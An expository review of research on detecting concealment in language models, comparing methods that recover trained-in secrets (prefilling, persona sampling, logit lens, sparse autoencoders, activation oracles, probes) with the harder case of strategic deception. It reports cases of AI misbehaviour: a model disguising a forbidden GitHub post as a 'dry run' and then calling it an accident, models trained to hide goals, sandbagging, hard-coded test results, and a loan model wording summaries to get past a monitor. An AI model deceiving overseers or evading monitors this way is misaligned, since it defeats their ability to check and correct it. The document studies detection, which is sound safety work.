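# Whether methods that find trained-in secrets in language models can detect strategic deception

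## Two kinds of concealment: a secret put in by training and a deception the model chooses

Researchers have built a range of methods for detecting when a large language model writes something that contradicts the information it is working from. They often test these methods on models they have trained to keep a secret and deny having it, because then they know the right answer. But they worry about a capable model that decides for itself to conceal something no researcher put there. Whether a method that finds planted secrets would also detect that kind of concealment is an open question.

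Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a version of the open model Qwen 3.6 27B to treat its user as a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*, though nothing in the English gave the speaker's gender. When a user asked outright whether the model thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about that. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced this design a year earlier in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

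Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, describes a contrasting case. An earlier version of the model had been told to take only read-only actions, but it needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment and added a line that printed "dry run — not actually posting". When the command was refused, the model claimed that the command had been an accident.

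Both models gave accounts that did not match what they had just done. Cooney and colleagues knew beforehand what their model would deny because they had written the instructions for it, while Anthropic had to work out what had happened from the command.

### The tools and their names

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, then shape it into an assistant in a stage called post-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Narrow fine-tuning uses examples that concentrate on one behaviour, such as assuming that the user is a woman. The alternative is integrated training, in which the developer includes the same examples in ordinary post-training instead of adding them afterwards.

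A trained-in secret is a fact, instruction or goal that researchers fine-tune a model to use and to deny having. A model with such a secret is one kind of model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a fault so that researchers can test methods on a case where they know the truth. The auditor, who tries to find the secret, may be a person or another model. In the experiments of Cywiński and colleagues, it is a second, smaller language model that reads an exchange and any clues a method has extracted, then guesses the secret.

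Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor can ask the model questions, or write the start of its answer ("My secret is:") and let it finish. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can read this reasoning and judge whether the answer is a lie.

White-box methods read or change a model's weights or its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Cywiński and colleagues reason that a model that acts on a fact must represent it somewhere, so the activations should carry a trace of the fact even when the answer does not. The simplest tool for finding that trace is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as honest or lying. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people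 then try to interpret those features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in words, about another model's activations.

### Keeping quiet, stating a falsehood, misleading

Secrecy is using information without stating it. One of the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word but never says it. The hints are true and the player knows there is a word to find, so the model doesn't give anyone a false belief.

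A knowing falsehood is a statement that a model makes while believing it false, whatever the motive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports a clear example. Gemma 3 27B was given a multiple-choice question about viruses, with a prompt that claimed a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon and asked for only a single letter. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter and then added that its response was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's goal. Since Gemma disclosed this, it was probably not trying to fool the user.

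Strategic deception needs a purpose. Smith and colleagues define it as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome", and they credit the idea to several earlier works, including one from 2023 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Because the definition uses the word "attempting", it also covers failed deceptions. Their standard example is a poker player who bluffs so that an opponent will fold. A player can also try to mislead without withholding anything or saying anything false, by truthfully announcing a weak hand and expecting the opponent not to believe it.

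Cases that matter in practice usually mix all of these, and researchers disagree about which mixture to call a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, require that a statement contradict the model's belief and that the model intend the listener to accept it. Cooney and colleagues do not require intent. The two definitions differ less in practice than they seem to, because Ren and colleagues do not check for intent answer by answer. They write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and compare what the model says under pressure with what it believes. To establish the belief, they ask about the same matter three times without the pressure, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Under this scheme, a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate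 but honest, and a model that only withholds the truth does not count as lying.

The denial in the gender example is a false statement about what the model is doing, but it is a knowing falsehood only if the model believes it is false when it answers. Fine-tuning might change what the model believes, or it might only instill a habit of producing certain words after certain questions. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that training has led to call the sky green, and say it is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

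It is harder still to tell whether the denial is strategic. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. At the bottom is the stick insect, whose body fools predators without the insect doing anything. Higher up is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may have no view about its owner's beliefs, only a learned link between whining and the garden. At the top is the bluffing poker player, who would act differently with a different opponent. Earlier researchers had trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, and Smith and colleagues put it at the dog's level. Changing the audience can help distinguish habit from strategy. If a dog keeps whining when its owner has plainly stopped believing it, the dog is probably acting out of habit. The gender model's training included the same kind of denials it later gave,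 so it may well belong at the dog's level too.

The GitHub incident looks more like the poker player's bluff, because a false label on a forbidden command is useful only if somebody reads and believes it. But one incident does not prove that the model wrote the label for a reader, and Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no deception sustained over a long stretch of work.

Given these difficulties, some researchers try to detect knowing falsehoods, whatever the motive. Smith and colleagues reason that a deceiver needs to be able to say false things knowingly, so a good falsehood detector should also catch deceivers. Such a detector would miss a model that deceives through its actions or through true but misleading statements. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards, which would force it to make a statement that the detector can examine.

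### Why researchers plant secrets

To measure how good a detector is, researchers need a set of answers they already know to be honest or dishonest. The easiest way to get one is to tell a model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise answers correctly.

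Such rules assume that a model's beliefs stay the same when its instructions change, but they may not. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. A model may also treat its instructions as a request for fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to play a secret service agent hiding a breach from the President, it wrote stage directions ("I snap to attention") around its false assurance.

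The labels can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. Cooney and colleagues examined a public dataset in which models answer hazardous science questions wrongly under pressure. They asked another model without the usual refusals whether it agreed with the official answers. It disagreed in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. They were unsure how much this distorts published results.

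Lies that models tell without being prompted to would be better for testing detection methods, but they are rare and at least as hard to label as prompted lies. Training a secret into the model avoids much of this difficulty, because the researcher chooses the secret, the prompt doesn't reveal it, and the auditor's guess can be checked against it.

The method has a limitation that Cooney and colleagues describe as a circularity. To show that a model organism is lying, its makers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, and that is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore use only organisms whose lies somebody can detect in at least some setting, so the test excludes any model whose concealment leaves no readable trace anywhere.

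### How to score a detector

Two scores run through the experiments on lie detection. Suppose a detector examines 100 lies and 100 honest answers. It flags 30 of the lies and, wrongly, 10 of the honest answers. It has caught 0.30 of the lies and passed 0.90 of the honest answers. Balanced accuracy is the mean of those shares:

(0.30 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.60

A detector that flags everything scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A detector that flags nothing also scores 0.5, as does a coin toss on average, so 0.5 counts as chance. Plain accuracy would give a useless detector too high a score. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

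Most detectors give each answer a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, and again 0.5 is chance.

A detector can have a high AUROC but a balanced accuracy no better than chance if its threshold is badly placed. Suppose it gives three honest answers scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and three lies scores of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the researchers had set the threshold at 0.60 using other data, the detector would flag nothing and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A threshold of 0.35 would catch two of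 the three lies with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

Cooney and colleagues found a difference between two real probes that AUROC alone would not have shown. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies to everyday requests, then applied the probes to their trained organisms. One probe, which follows a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. Another, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

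Small errors in setting the threshold can also change the measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set its threshold using individual token scores pooled across answers, whereas the described method used one average score per answer. Correcting this lowered the share caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

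The best score to use depends on the purpose. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) relies mainly on AUROC because it tests whether activations separate truth from deception at all, and it acknowledges that a deployed detector would need a strict limit on false alarms. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports balanced accuracy both at a threshold fixed on ordinary replies and at thresholds set on each dataset, and labels the latter "oracle". The label is apt because setting a threshold that way requires already knowing which answers are lies.

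False alarms matter more when deception is rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour like the GitHub case in fewer than two completions per million (0.0002%). A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 honest completions per million. The true rate of deception may be higher, since monitoring counts only the cases it catches, but it would have to be far higher before such a detector could run without a further check.

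### The question, stated exactly

A method transfers if its success on one kind of case holds on another kind that nobody built or tuned it for. For the black-box and white-box methods above, the first kind is a model organism whose secret the researchers chose. The second is a capable model that misleads someone to serve an aim it is pursuing, where no researcher planted the concealment or knows what the model is hiding.

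The fair measure for a lie detector is balanced accuracy with the threshold carried over unchanged, because nobody has a set of labelled strategic deceptions on which to reset it. AUROC is also useful because it helps distinguish a detector that has lost the signal from one whose threshold is merely no longer right. For methods that try to recover the content of a secret, the measure is how often an auditor using them names the secret, compared with an auditor who sees only the conversation.

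How much transfer is enough depends on how the result will be used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools in an audit, where a moderate signal is useful even if it tracks general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. The strong hope is that a detector can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", with at least 95% probability, as part of an argument that the model is safe to use. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 might be enough for the weak hope but is far too low for the strong one.

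## How secrets are trained into models and recovered

Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of secret-keeping model for their October 2025 comparison of recovery methods. Other teams have since reused the models, so how the models were trained matters for a good deal of later work.

### Three models and their secrets

The team fine-tuned each model from an openly available chat model, using conversations in which the assistant uses the secret and others in which it declines to reveal it. They added unrelated chat, with about ten times as many turns, because in an earlier draft the white-box methods had done unrealistically well on a model trained without such chat.

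The Taboo model, which plays the guessing game, is a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Its training set holds 300 examples of giving hints and 150 in which a user demands the word and the assistant declines. The word never appears in the data. For "gold", one training hint mentions an element whose abbreviation is also Australia's country code, and another mentions Olympic victories and wedding rings. The model has to learn during training what the hints have in common. To check that it had learned the word, the team asked the trained model 1,000 times for one obvious hint and had GPT-4 rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each hint pointed to the word. For comparison, they ran the same test on the original Gemma with the word in its prompt.

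The side-instruction model is a version of Meta's much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Its prompts contain an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a common scheme for encoding data as letters and digits. In one training example, the question is when smartphones were first made and the encoded instruction is to reply as a telegram. The reply is a history of the smartphone in capitals, with "STOP" between the sentences. The team trained the model on 43,092 examples of following such instructions and 5,000 of keeping them secret. They then tested it on 20 new instructions, with ten questions each, and used GPT-4.1 to rate how well the replies followed them.

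The User Gender model, again built on Gemma 2 9B, comes in a female and a male version. Its 500 main training examples are questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. For example, the female version learns to recommend 18 mg of iron a day and the male version 8 mg. Another 150 examples teach the model to decline when users ask what their own gender is. The trained model then began to confuse "my gender" with "your gender", so the team added 75 examples in which it explains that an AI has no gender. The team tested whether each version had learned the user's gender with 400 two-option questions that depend on it, such as which sex chromosomes the user has.

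These tests show that a model uses the secret. But two of the three models mostly refuse to answer questions about it, and a refusal doesn't have to contain a false statement.

### Making the model finish a sentence

The most successful methods are black-box ones. They rely on a chat model choosing each token based on all the text before it, including text it didn't write. Prefilling exploits this by writing the start of the assistant's reply for it. A refusal normally starts in the first few words, so if the reply already reads "The gender I've concluded for you is:", the natural continuation is a gender.

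The exact wording of the opening mattered a great deal for the User Gender model. The team tried ten openings on a separate set of prompts, and accuracy ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, where chance is 50%. They used the best opening in the main test. Wording mattered far less for the side-instruction model, on which all ten openings scored at least 98%. Choosing an opening this way requires some cases where the answer is already known, so an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to guess which opening to trust.

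A second technique, called user persona sampling, gets the model to reveal the secret while writing as the user. The auditor supplies an assistant message that declines to guess the user's gender, adds the marker that opens a user's turn, and begins that turn with "For your information, I am:". The model then predicts what the user would say next. This works because the training against disclosure covered only what the assistant says, so a model that has learned the user's gender can still use it when writing the user's lines.

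The team also tried sampling with more randomness and using a long prompt full of examples in which an assistant gives secrets away, but neither helped much.

### Reading the secret from activations

The logit lens, one of the white-box methods, takes a shortcut to the model's last step. Normally the model multiplies its final activation by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to the activation at an earlier layer:

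p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the Taboo experiment. The hidden word "smile" became probable around layers 30 to 37 while the model was writing hints, although the model never wrote the word. The probability often peaked at small words such as "a" and "the", where a noun could come next.

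A similar method, token similarity, compares the activation with the vector that represents each token in the vocabulary and lists the tokens that match best.

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor features instead of tokens. Many features are active on almost any text and say nothing about the secret, so the October team needed a way to rank them. They borrowed an idea from search engines, which give extra weight to rare words:

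score = average activation × log(1 / density)

Density is the share of tokens in a large body of ordinary text on which the feature is active. For example, a feature with an average activation of 4 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 4 × ln(1,000), or about 27.6. A feature with an average activation of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores 10 × ln(2), or about 6.9. The rarer feature ranks higher despite its weaker activation. The auditor then sees either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens that most resemble them.

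In a cruder approach, the researchers added random noise to the activations at one layer and let the model continue writing. They hoped the noise would disrupt the learned concealment before it destroyed the model's knowledge of the secret.

Methods that read activations also require someone to choose which tokens to read. The team read the Taboo model's activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the User Gender model's at words like "I" and "my" in the user's message, and the side-instruction model's at the encoded text. These choices make sense for people who know what each model is hiding.

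### What the auditor could name

The small auditor model stands in for overseers who are weaker than the systems they check. In each trial, it receives a single exchange and the output of one method, and is told whether to look for a single secret word, one of two genders, or a short instruction about style. It gets one guess for the word or gender and five for the style instruction. GPT-4 scores the closest of the five by how similar it is in meaning to the true instruction.

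The team used two sets of prompts. The standard prompts are ordinary requests, such as asking the Taboo model for a hint, so the reply may give the secret away. The direct prompts are demands for the secret, sometimes written as a command from a fake administrator, and the model usually refuses. The table gives the auditor's average percentage score on the direct prompts.

| Clues given to the auditor | Taboo | Side instruction | User Gender |
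|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Token similarity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Added noise | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User persona sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Having the model finish a sentence worked better than every white-box method and scored nearly perfectly on two of the models. The white-box methods also provided useful information, but none was best in every case. SAE descriptions were excellent for gender but poor for the encoded instruction, where token similarity did better.

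No method worked well on Taboo when the auditor asked directly. But on the standard prompts, the logit lens raised the auditor's success on the same model from 42.1% to 84.0%. As a control, the team extracted the same kind of clues from the original Gemma, which has no secret, and success fell to 19.4%. So the logit lens was detecting something that fine-tuning had added.

The collapse probably happens because a model can refuse without calling up the secret. It has to use the idea of gold to write a hint about gold, but not to write "I'm sorry, but I can't reveal the word". Cywiński and colleagues think that the activations behind a refusal therefore contain the secret only some of the time. Auditors would thus do better to read a model's activations while it is acting on what it knows than while it is refusing to answer questions.

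The earlier Taboo experiment fits this explanation. The researchers also prefilled the answer there. The models named their words in 2.0% of attempts on an empty prompt and 57.5% after three turns of the game, which Cywiński and colleagues describe as a warm-up. Those models had no unrelated chat in their training, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the October ones.

Prefilling failed on the October Taboo model for another reason. The model rarely refused to complete the sentence, but it often used a wrong word, such as "secret". The team suspected that fine-tuning had suppressed the English token but not the concept, so it asked for the word in other languages. This still produced refusals without a prefill, but success rose sharply with one. An auditor working only in English would have concluded that the secret was well protected. Adding noise to the prefilled answer made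 almost no difference (4.7% against 4.3%).

Special tools are also not always needed to recover a secret. In the earlier experiment, a second model, Gemma 3 12B, guessed the word correctly 54.5% of the time just by reading the hints. The October team acknowledged that a capable auditor might uncover their models' secrets through a longer conversation. Researchers have since applied the same methods to censored models, whose concealment was not created for a test.

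### Auditors who are not told what to look for

When the secret is a fact, such as a word or a gender, the auditor knows beforehand what kind of answer to look for. A hidden goal is harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what behaviour it would produce. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find one in an auditing game, in which teams investigate a model without knowing what its makers have done to it. The model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, auditors with only black-box access could not pick out models that deliberately did badly on tests.

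Such games need willing experts, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with a language-model agent and the single target with 56. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They fine-tuned each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One used 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. The other used 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4, a fictional model whose role the target then plays.

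Many of these models would admit to the behaviour when asked. Anthropic reports that the document-trained ones confessed on more than half of a set of unseen prompts. To train the models not to confess, the researchers built an automatic interrogator, collected the confessions it obtained, and had another model rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. Half of the targets were trained only on the rewritten answers. The other half were also trained on the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, using KTO. This second group was less likely to confess. There are 56 models in total, covering 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each behaviour, and two ways of training the models not to confess.

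The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat freely with the target and usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it prefill answers, sample the user's turn or have the model continue raw text did not help, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0% for all three. This is surprising, given how well the first two worked on the secret-keeping models. The agent used these methods badly. It often prefilled words that the target would probably have said anyway, and it did not try text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

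Performance changed when another model took over writing many varied openings, running the target on all of them and returning the results. Text continuation then reached 58.0%, sampling the user's turn 53.2%, and prefilling 51.6%, the best results of all the tools. One target, trained to be upbeat only with Anthropic's researchers, looked normal to the agent in chat. When the target wrote the user's turns, it repeatedly produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent worked out the trained behavior in 14 of 16 runs.

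This worked because the target was reproducing its training data, which included such users in thousands of conversations. A model that developed a concealed aim without being trained on demonstrations of it might have nothing so recognisable to reproduce.

White-box tools gave mixed results. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features that pointed towards governance and regulation. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Over the whole benchmark, SAEs and the logit lens added little. Steering the target towards honesty, by adding a vector to its activations, cut success to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

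Sheshadri and colleagues call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces the right evidence but doesn't help the agent using it. In one case, the agent was investigating a model that faked solutions by hard-coding the expected test results. It saw strongly relevant SAE features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but asked only general questions about puzzles. The gap also matters for the secret-keeping results, because the auditor's instructions in that work had already narrowed the search to one kind of secret.

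The most important result for the question of transfer is that the agent's success varied with how the target models were trained. On document-trained models with the weaker silencing, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average across tools. On conversation-trained models with the stronger silencing, it succeeded in 22.2%. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models, and nine of the 12 did worse. The same people built all the models from the same base model, with the same 14 behaviours. If a tool can lose its value when the same secret is trained in differently, good results on one training recipe are weak evidence that the tool will work on a model that acquired its concealment in some other way.

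### Asking another model what the activations mean

With activation oracles, an auditor does not have to interpret tokens and feature labels. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs from the same kind of model they wanted to examine.

To use one, the auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations. The auditor then writes a question for the oracle, such as what word the assistant is hiding, with a row of question marks in front of it as placeholders. At an early layer, the oracle's own activation at each placeholder receives one of the recorded activations:

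h′ = h + |h| × (v / |v|)

Here v is the activation from the suspect model and h is the oracle's own activation. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing v's direction, so activations of very different sizes have a comparable effect.

The oracle learns to read these inputs from about a million examples. In some, it describes the instructions a model was following. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is positive or a statement is true. Most of the variety comes from a task with no human labels, in which the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it. None of the training examples involve secrets or use activations from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle's success on secret-keeping models is a small instance of transfer.

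Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on the October models with the direct prompts. On Taboo it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the side instruction it scored 59% against 52%, well short of the 96% that prefilling had achieved. The oracle used a single question for each task, whereas the earlier methods had needed pipelines built for each model. However, the researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on separate data. Broader training helped, with the oracle trained on the full mixture of tasks scoring best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

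A harder test used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracle saw only the activations from a sentence giving a person's name and had to state, for example, their favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly but scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Fine-tuning may have taught them to complete certain sentences more than it gave them facts they could use freely, which would leave less for an oracle to find.

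The test used bare names because an oracle can often reconstruct the text behind an activation. It may then answer from that text, as any reader could, and appear to have found something the model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers at once. It also describes answers so generic that nothing could prove them wrong. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracle often guesses wrongly, and answers even when it has little information. For an auditor who doesn't know the truth, a fluent wrong answer may be worse than a list of odd tokens.

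The standard experiment also assumes that the oracle can be trained on the original model, which has no secret, before it examines the copy that does. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* removes that assumption by training oracles on the activations of five Taboo models that were already hiding words such as "moon" and "leaf". The oracles learned not to report the hidden word, even though it could still be decoded from the activations of both the Taboo model and the oracle.

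MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises further work by Fornasiere and colleagues, which found that oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model. They tested a worst case, in which the base model already showed its quirk in full. A developer could try to avoid the problem by training the oracle on an early snapshot of a model and using it on later ones, but Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether that would work. The developer would also need a snapshot from before the concealment began. For a planted secret, this is the model before fine-tuning, but there is no obvious snapshot to choose when nobody planted anything.

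## The arguments for full transfer, no transfer and partial transfer

A method that finds trained-in secrets should also detect strategic deception if both leave the same traces in a model. But if the methods work only because of how researchers build their test models, success on those models is no evidence that they can detect strategic deception. The results may instead be limited evidence, and we may learn more from a method's failures than from its successes.

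### Full transfer

The case for full transfer combines claims that researchers have mostly made separately:

1. A model that acts on a piece of information must represent it somewhere in its activations.
2. Stating something it believes false puts a model in a different internal state from answering honestly, and the difference is much the same whatever led to the falsehood.
3. A method that reads the information, or the sign of falsehood, works the same way however either came to be there.
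4. So a method that works on trained-in secrets will also work on strategic deception.

Cywiński and colleagues rely on the claim about representation when they use the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Cooney and colleagues think models probably encode whether their current output is honest. Neither group concludes that transfer is complete, but anyone who trusts such a method on a model with unknown aims is assuming that transfer is nearly complete.

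The claim that a model must represent what it acts on is most plausible when the secret is a word or the user's gender, and less certain for aims and plans. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent may learn to expect these moves, but the program may find each one by searching through possible positions, with no internal component that stands for "discovered attack". Smith and colleagues doubt that today's language models work in quite this way, but they think models that reason in activations instead of words might have something in common with such a search.

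Part of the disagreement is about what a belief is. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. On this account, a model could have a belief or an aim without a separate internal item for a tool to find. Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that expresses it. Their account makes it true by definition that a model with beliefs represents them internally, but then nobody can be sure from behaviour alone that a model has beliefs.

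Even a clearly represented fact can be read only while the model is using it. This is probably why the logit lens found the Taboo word while the model was giving hints but mostly missed it during refusals. The sign of falsehood may also be present only some of the time. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained probes on answers in which a model deceived without instruction. Probes that read the answer itself had a balanced accuracy of 0.93, but those that read the last token before the answer had 0.53, which is close to chance. By contrast, *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports activations that predict deceptive behaviour before the model has decided what to do. Each result comes from a single model or model family, and the timing may depend on the task.

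Whether falsehoods share an internal signature is an empirical question, and Luikham tested it directly on Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, followed by a question about the fact. In one set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out. In the other set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another model judged whether it had done so. For each set, Luikham subtracted the average activation for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones. This gives a direction in activation space, and two directions a and b can be compared by their cosine:

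cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for invention and 0.435 for omission. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and two random directions in this model would have a cosine of about 0.011. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is about 27% for invention and 19% for omission. The overlap is far above chance, but most of each direction is not shared. The cosines rose when Luikham removed general differences between the two sets of prompts, so those differences caused some of the mismatch.

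The shared part also affects the model's behavior. When Luikham added the direction for instructed invention to the model's activations on the spontaneous prompts, the average invention score rose from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception reached at best 0.89 on spontaneous deception. The weaker direction matters in practice, because researchers can produce instructed lies in any quantity but have few spontaneous ones. Probes that had to tell invention from omission did much worse. After training on instructed answers, they correctly classified 99.5% of the honest spontaneous answers but only 16.4% of the inventions and 39.3% of the omissions.

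*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a sharper drop. Its detectors for two Llama models had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on a test that mixed instructed and spontaneous deception. The scores were between 0.90 and 1.00 on the instructed cases alone, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on the spontaneous ones. The two studies used different prompts and detectors, so they don't give a single estimate of how much transfers. But they rule out the simplest form of the argument, in which one signature appears equally strongly in every falsehood.

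Transfer might not require a single direction that marks all lies, and Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) don't assume one in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes, which combine information from several layers and many tokens, on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many of the transcripts take an existing exchange and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a true or false reply. Such a probe can learn several signatures of lying, and a new lie only has to resemble some of them to be detected.

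Nearly all the falsehoods in this training set are contextual, meaning they contradict something widely known or something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output. A reader can label them without knowing anything about the model. The researchers then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods, which a reader can't identify from the text alone. For example, "I have no hidden goal" is a lie only if the model has one. The probes transferred well to most of the organisms with hidden goals, with AUROCs above 0.90 on five of eight.

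This is the best support for the argument so far, because the researchers didn't build the training data around hidden goals. But the result covers only false statements, and a strategic model could mislead without making any.

### No transfer

Those who expect no transfer point to how the test models are made. Each method relies on assumptions about the model it examines, and many of these assumptions hold for trained-in secrets because of choices the researchers made. A model that concealed something for its own purposes might satisfy none of them, in which case success on trained-in secrets would not be evidence that the methods work on it. The table lists seven differences between the two kinds of model and the assumption each could make false.

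| | Trained-in secret | Strategic deception | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | One supervised training run | Possibly a long pipeline with reinforcement learning | The secret has a compact trace that the logit lens or an SAE can pick out |
| Content | A fixed fact, instruction or goal | Possibly a plan formed during the conversation | The hidden matter corresponds to a word or feature that a tool can list |
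| Timing | In use on prompts that the researchers can choose | Possibly in use only on rare occasions | The auditor examines the model while the secret is active |
| Denial | Often a trained reflex | A choice that depends on who is watching | Changing the speaker or the opening words gets round the denial |
| Auditor's advance knowledge | The kind of secret is known | The kind of secret is unknown | The auditor can choose suitable questions and tokens |
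| Unmodified model | The original is available | There may be no version from before the concealment | A comparison with the original isolates the secret |
| Adaptation to the auditor | The secret and its denial are fixed beforehand | The model may respond to the audit | Results from a test also hold in use |

The effect of a secret's origin on detection is uncertain. Cywiński and colleagues trained each of their models in a single supervised run, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Developers of advanced models also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without showing the model what to write. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a secret that arose more naturally might be spread more widely through the model's activations and be harder to extract, but they did not test this.

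Reinforcement learning can also produce concealment that involves no strategy. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to assess loan applications. It wrote a summary of each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think that, given such a narrow task, the model had more likely learned to write harshly about some nationalities than planned to hide its reasons. Concealment can therefore emerge from reinforcement learning, as strategic deception might, and still be a learned habit, like the denials of a model trained to keep a secret.

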